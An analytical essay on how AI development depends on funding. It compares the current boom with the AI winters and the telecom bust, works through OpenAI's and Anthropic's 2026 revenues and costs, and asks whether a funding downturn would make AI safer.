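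Chips and other computing equipment make up more than half the cost of an AI data center. Buildings, cooling and power supplies last much longer, so they are more like fiber. Their value depends on location, because a remote site with a large grid connection may have few other uses. Anyone with a copy of a trained model can also keep running it after a bust, but better models soon replace it.

### What carries over to today

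The AI winters mostly began when public funders cut back, but most AI funding today is private. In the 1970s, one agency could reshape American AI research by changing its priorities because the field had almost nothing to sell. Frontier developers now have many investors and customers, so no single funder could cut off the whole field. But private investors react faster to markets. American government spending on AI rose in the fiscal year of the October 1987 stock market crash, whereas in 2022 investors from outside the venture industry withdrew within months.

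The biggest difference between the current AI boom and the expert systems boom is revenue. In the late 1990s, the North American market for commercial AI was worth about $360 million a year, based on National Research Council figures. Anthropic took in more than 30 times that amount in a single quarter of 2026. But revenue alone does not protect a company with large debts. WorldCom reported about $35 billion of revenue for 2001 and went bankrupt in July 2002, after admitting to accounting fraud.

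The present boom's debts make it look much more like the telecom boom than like either AI winter. No lender lost money when DARPA redirected its research budget. The telecom industry's $500 billion of investment equals more than $900 billion in today's prices, and the publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing alone now exceeds $1.1 trillion. Some smaller data center owners are in a position similar to Global Crossing's.

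Rapid technical improvement could help prevent a bust or make one worse. Expert systems failed partly because they stopped getting better, whereas today's models are improving quickly. But fiber network technology was also improving quickly, and that worsened the glut. If developers learn to do the same work with a tenth of the computing, customers gain at once, but the owners of existing data centers gain only if demand grows about tenfold.

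The cost of research has changed most since the AI winters. Neural network researchers got through the second winter on university salaries and ordinary computers because their experiments were small. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, a sum no university could replace. A bust could therefore stop the largest experiments outright, which neither winter could do because nobody was running experiments that large. It might also let researchers buy second-hand chips they could never afford before, provided the chips are still worth running.

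## Which AI futures depend on continued funding

Any forecast of AI progress implies an amount of computing power that somebody has to pay for, even if the forecasters never mention money. A simple test is to convert the computing power into dollars and ask who could supply them. Revenue matters most, because a developer can spend what its customers pay whatever the financial markets think of it. Investors, lenders or governments have to cover the rest:

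outside money needed = costs − revenue

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rebound after a period of slower growth, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the same quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The table compares both companies' revenue with their operating costs. OpenAI's figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarized by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's costs are calculated from Nolan's profit margin figures. Both companies' costs exclude stock-based pay, and Anthropic's also exclude charitable donations.

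| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $9.4 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |

OpenAI lost $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. Its total loss still grew, because costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. Operating losses are only a rough guide to how much cash a company needs, since customers may pay in advance and suppliers may wait for their money.

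Computing is the largest cost at both companies. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, which is more than its third-quarter revenue. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, about half of it on capacity rented at short notice. The company says such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

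Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), so the difference could be large.

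Annualized revenue, which scales revenue from a recent short period up to a full year, is less reliable than either. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

### How fast revenue has to grow

A developer whose costs C exceed its revenue R will break even after T years if its revenue multiplies each year by

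required revenue growth = cost growth × (C ÷ R)^(1/T)

OpenAI's costs were 2.09 times its revenue in the third quarter, which gives these rates:

| Yearly growth in OpenAI's costs | Revenue growth to break even in two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times a year | 1.2 times a year |
| 2 times | 2.9 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| 3 times | 4.3 times a year | 3.6 times a year |

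OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times as high as a year earlier. If revenue keeps growing at that rate and costs double every year, OpenAI will break even in a little under three years and need roughly $150 billion of outside money before then. If costs triple every year, as its spending on computing recently has, the gap between its costs and revenue will keep widening. In the latest quarter, revenue rose by 49 percent and costs by 24 percent. At those rates OpenAI would break even in about a year, but one quarter is weak evidence that they will last.

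Anthropic has already come close to breaking even. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it lost only $567 million with all its costs included, mainly because revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, partly because price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. At that quarterly rate, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold a year, only slightly faster than the fourfold growth of its computing bill. A further slowdown would make Anthropic dependent on investors again, unless it also slowed its spending.

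For now, investors are willing to fund AI. In November, Anthropic raised $107.3 billion from its listing and a private sale of shares to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Yet earlier that month large investors had questioned its $1.5 trillion valuation, and a smaller or later listing seemed possible (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*). One research firm thought the company might be worth as little as $144 billion. At that valuation, Anthropic would have had to sell 43 percent of its shares to raise $107.3 billion, instead of about 7 percent.

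### If spending keeps growing until 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) examines whether electricity, chip production, training data and communication delays between chips will limit the growth of AI training. It concludes that by 2030 a developer could probably train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 required. It treats money as a separate question, noting that such a run would require hundreds of billions of dollars and that developers might not choose to spend it.

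In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly write that chip production is unlikely to prevent growth at current rates before 2030 "if investment is sustained". They add that uncertainty about future investment is a major reason why AI's capabilities in the coming years are hard to predict. In their summary they say that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, but later they project about 3,000-fold growth if the recent trend of fivefold growth a year continues. These figures correspond to three and five years of growth at that rate.

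The choice greatly affects the cost. The table starts from Grok 4's training run, the largest known, which cost about $1.1 billion at rental prices. It assumes that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year for five years. The last column also assumes that the final training run uses a fifth of a developer's R&D compute, near the upper end of what companies have disclosed.

| Largest run in 2030 | Training operations | Cost of the run | R&D compute that year |
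|---|---|---|---|
| 125 times Grok 4 | 6 × 10^28 | $37 billion | $185 billion |
| 10,000 times GPT-4 | 2 × 10^29 | $120 billion | $600 billion |
| 3,000 times Grok 4 | 1.5 × 10^30 | $890 billion | $4.4 trillion |

A large developer could conceivably pay for the first. For the second, a company would need a research budget about as large as the total that the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026, unless it spent a far larger share of its budget on a single run. The third is unaffordable, since $4.4 trillion is close to 4 percent of the world economy.

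OpenAI's own bill supports the same conclusion. From $50 billion in 2026, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030 if it tripled every year, or $800 billion if it doubled. In the doubling case, if its other costs also doubled every year, OpenAI would need about $1.3 trillion of revenue in 2030 to break even, more than Amazon and Alphabet's combined revenue in 2025. Its revenue would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 every year for four years. It grew slightly faster than that last year, but from a much smaller base.

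In *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), Epoch AI projected that the largest training clusters would cost more than $100 billion by 2030, and argued that developers could justify this if their revenue kept growing on trend. Revenue has since grown quickly enough for that argument to remain credible. So spending can plausibly rise until 2030, but not at the pace of recent years.

### If spending levels off

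If AI developers stopped increasing their costs, they would soon need little money from investors. OpenAI could break even in two years if its revenue grew about 45 percent a year, but it would need roughly $50 billion in the meantime. Anthropic would start making a large profit almost immediately.

Getting there may be harder, because investors have paid prices that assume rapid growth. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized revenue. After the 2022 downturn, recently listed technology companies were worth less than 8 times their sales. At 8 times, Anthropic would be worth about $540 billion, and anyone who bought at the listing price would have lost nearly two thirds of their money. OpenAI might then struggle to raise even $50 billion. Developers would also not want to level off alone, since rivals could use the pause to take their customers.

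The closest numerical forecast of this future comes from Whitfill and colleagues, who projected a four-year delay in the arrival of agents that complete month-long tasks half the time. They assumed that after 2030, when OpenAI's spending projections end, computing power would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. Growth slows in this scenario but doesn't stop, so completely flat spending would cause longer delays in their model.

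Bengio and colleagues also describe four possible futures that the OECD developed. In the scenario where progress slows, AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants that still have trouble learning new skills. Investors see lower returns, and developers can't expand as quickly. Reduced funding is only part of the cause, because disappointing technology discourages investors in the first place. If funding and progress slowed together in 2028, it would be hard to tell which had caused the other.

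### If funding collapses for two or three years

OpenAI would be in serious trouble if outside funding stopped now. Its adjusted operating loss is running at about $44 billion a year. If half of its $50 billion computing budget goes to research, the same share as in 2025, stopping all research computing would save only $25 billion. To cover the rest of the loss, the company would have to cut staff, restrict its free products or find much more revenue.

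OpenAI's suppliers might help if its funding fell short. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft is also a large shareholder, so it might accept late payment to avoid losing both a customer and the value of its stake.

Anthropic could last much longer. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the November share sales brought the total to more than $250 billion. That would cover operating costs at the third-quarter rate for more than four years with no revenue. The danger is its purchase commitments and leases, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, they would cost about $45 billion a year, two thirds of current revenue. Payments will probably be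 higher in the early years, because chip leases are much shorter than building leases.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could keep developing AI with money from their other businesses, though on smaller budgets. A collapse in funding would therefore leave fewer frontier developers, most of them within large technology companies, with Anthropic as a possible exception. Because so much equipment is already on order, the full effect on models would probably not appear until 2028 or later.

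None of the main published forecasts quantifies a collapse in AI funding. The OECD lists a "significant drop in AI investment" among several things that could cause its scenario in which progress stalls. In that scenario, AI systems in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. Software agents may have passed that point already. If time horizons doubled every four months from the one METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025, they would have reached about 36 hours by December 2026. A stall today would leave much more capable systems in use than the OECD scenario describes.

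Whitfill and colleagues' model fits a funding collapse poorly because, in its simplest form, the time horizon shrinks when research computing falls. In reality, developers would keep their existing models. According to an appendix on research labor, adding researchers to the model softens the effect of a computing shortage only if the number of researchers keeps growing. In a collapse, developers would cut researchers and computing at the same time.

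### If AI automates most research

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes in detail how AI could automate AI research. In early 2026, a fictional American developer makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster with AI's help. By March 2027, its AI systems program better than any human, and within months they do nearly all its research. The scenario includes a stock market boom in 2026, so funding never holds the developer back.

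The scenario nevertheless depends only modestly on continued funding, mainly because it ends so soon. Its compute forecast projects that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips. That is between the roughly 60 million that flat spending since 2025 would have produced and the 180 million that tripling every year would give. Companies have already ordered much of the equipment the scenario needs, so a funding slump beginning now would do little to rule it out on financial grounds.

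The OECD's fastest scenario also combines AI contributions to research with continued or faster growth in computing. Neither scenario tests whether automated research could continue without more money. Whitfill and colleagues' appendix provides a way to think about that. With research labor L included, their equation for the efficiency of algorithms becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

where E is computing power for experiments and α is the weight of labor in research. Suppose AI agents do all the labor on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of A lets those chips run twice as many agents. Then L grows in proportion to A while E stays constant, and the percentage growth of A depends on

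A^(αλ − β)

If αλ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, and progress accelerates without any new chips. If αλ is smaller, progress slows down. Their estimates put algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with computing growing fourfold and research staff 1.6-fold. On these figures, progress would sustain itself only if labor's weight, α, exceeded about 0.64. The estimate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain that this threshold could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and α itself is not well known. The calculation also assumes that a million agents can divide up research as easily as a thousand can, which is doubtful.

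Forecasters surveyed before the rapid progress of 2026 thought a dramatic acceleration was unlikely. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20 percent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is well short of that threefold speedup but makes one easier to imagine.

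Anthropic seems to expect automation to increase its need for computing. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Yet it also paid a premium for $5 billion of short-term computing capacity in a single quarter. If each chip produces more useful research, a developer has reason to buy more chips. Automation could therefore let progress continue after a loss of funding, but it could also attract more funding if developers can still raise money.

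### The argument that progress must come before 2030 or slow down

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, summed up a common argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) as "this decade or bust", and Benjamin Todd makes a similar case in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). The argument is that progress has been fast largely because companies kept multiplying their spending on computing. They could do so because they started small, but within a few years the sums become large compared with the whole economy. Electricity, chip factories and the supply of researchers become harder to expand at about the same time. If AI is not powerful enough by then to transform the economy or speed up its own development, progress should slow for a long time.

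If capital expenditure at the four largest technology companies kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would rise from $740 billion in 2026 to about $6.2 trillion in 2030, roughly 5 percent of the world economy. Financial analysts don't expect this, and the Goldman Sachs estimates of AI-related capital expenditure imply growth of only 16 percent a year from 2026 to 2031. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts also expect capital to become harder to find after 2030. Kebande (2026), in *The End of AI Exponentiation*, adds speculative investment and a shortage of good training data as limits, but doesn't estimate when any of the limits will take effect.

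One counterargument is that revenue from AI will raise the ceiling on spending. Workers receive roughly half of the world's income, or about $60 trillion a year. If AI could do a tenth of that work at the same price, it would earn $6 trillion a year, enough to support the spending just described. But it would have to do so by about 2030, and AI that could do that much work would nearly count as transformative already. Revenue could therefore raise the ceiling, but this doesn't establish that spending can keep multiplying if AI is useful without being transformative.

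Cheaper computing would only partly make up for flat spending. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if spending is flat and chips improve by 30 percent a year, effective computing power, which includes better algorithms, would grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year, compared with 14 in recent years. It would double every 17 months instead of every three. That would still be considerable progress by the standards of most technologies, so "slow down" is a better description than "bust".

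Governments could also fund AI. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4 percent of American economic output, equal to roughly $130 billion a year now. Amazon alone plans to invest more than that in 2026. A government would have to spend on AI as it would on a major war to make a large difference to total investment, and even then it could not continue the trend for long. If state money immediately doubled total investment, it would cover about 16 months of growth at 1.7 times a year.

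The argument is right about spending, and the slowdown in spending growth may come before 2030. It is weaker on capability, because time horizons have recently grown much faster than computing power alone would explain. If AI is now causing part of that growth, progress might continue after spending levels off. The argument already included this exception, but the evidence from 2026 makes it much more important.

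### Whether a downturn would make AI safer

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A funding downturn would give researchers longer to study a model's behavior, and legislators longer to write rules for it, before a more capable model replaced it. Two years of flat spending would leave a developer about 1.6 years behind its old path in computing power. The extra time would be most valuable if governments used it to make safety commitments binding, because most are still voluntary.

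But money for safety research can disappear in the same downturn. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, is the clearest case. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, with AI safety among its main causes. By September it had committed about $160 million. Its staff resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and warned that the fund probably could not honor many of its grants.

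Other donors could not easily fill the gap. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research at the time, got most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook, whose fortune shrank when Meta's shares fell that year. It paused most new AI safety grants while it worked out how much it could afford.

FTX's collapse hurt safety organizations much more than it hurt Anthropic. Anthropic had sold shares to FTX, which the bankruptcy managers could resell. Charities had given nothing in return for FTX's donations, so the managers could try to recover the money. They sought information about $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety, and the charity Effective Ventures agreed to repay about $27 million.

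The damage did not last. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the British government committed £100 million to a new group that became its AI safety institute, and private donations recovered. The Future Fund failed because of fraud, so an ordinary recession might do less harm. But safety charities may again depend on a single source of wealth. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recorded $2 billion of charges for a program that matches its employees' donations. Many of them joined because of the company's safety mission, so some of the money will probably support safety research. The value of these donations depends on Anthropic's share price.

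Financial pressure can also change how developers behave. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, which Landymore notes Sam Altman had once called a last resort. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of its revenue for the first nine months. A company that could not raise money would find it harder to turn such customers away or to delay a model for further tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also made clear that it will not slow down alone. A shortage of money would be unlikely to make it more willing to do so.

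A funding crash would leave fewer AI developers. Three companies can agree on safety rules more easily than ten, and regulators would have fewer to watch. But each remaining developer would have more power, and outsiders would have fewer models to compare. If a developer with important government customers were about to fail, its government might take it over. The United States has intervened in large companies before, rescuing General Motors in 2009 and taking a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A government owner could insist on more caution, or it could prioritize military uses and disclose less about accidents.

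Progress might also resume abruptly. A developer that bought the chips of two failed rivals of its own size would triple its computing power at once, nearly a year's growth at the old rate. It could then apply ideas that researchers had worked out on small models during the slump. It would be unlikely to catch up completely, because after two years of flat spending it would need about 35 times as much computing power to return to its earlier growth trend within a year, and nobody would have built the data centers. Even a partial jump could make safety tests and rules designed for weaker models inadequate.

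A crash in funding would delay AI development, but it would also cut safety budgets, concentrate control and make the recovery harder to predict. A gradual leveling off would provide a similar delay and avoid most of these problems, since developers could pay for safety work from their revenue and would have less reason to rush. People who want more time for safety research therefore have reason to prefer slower growth in spending to a collapse, and to secure money for that research before either begins.
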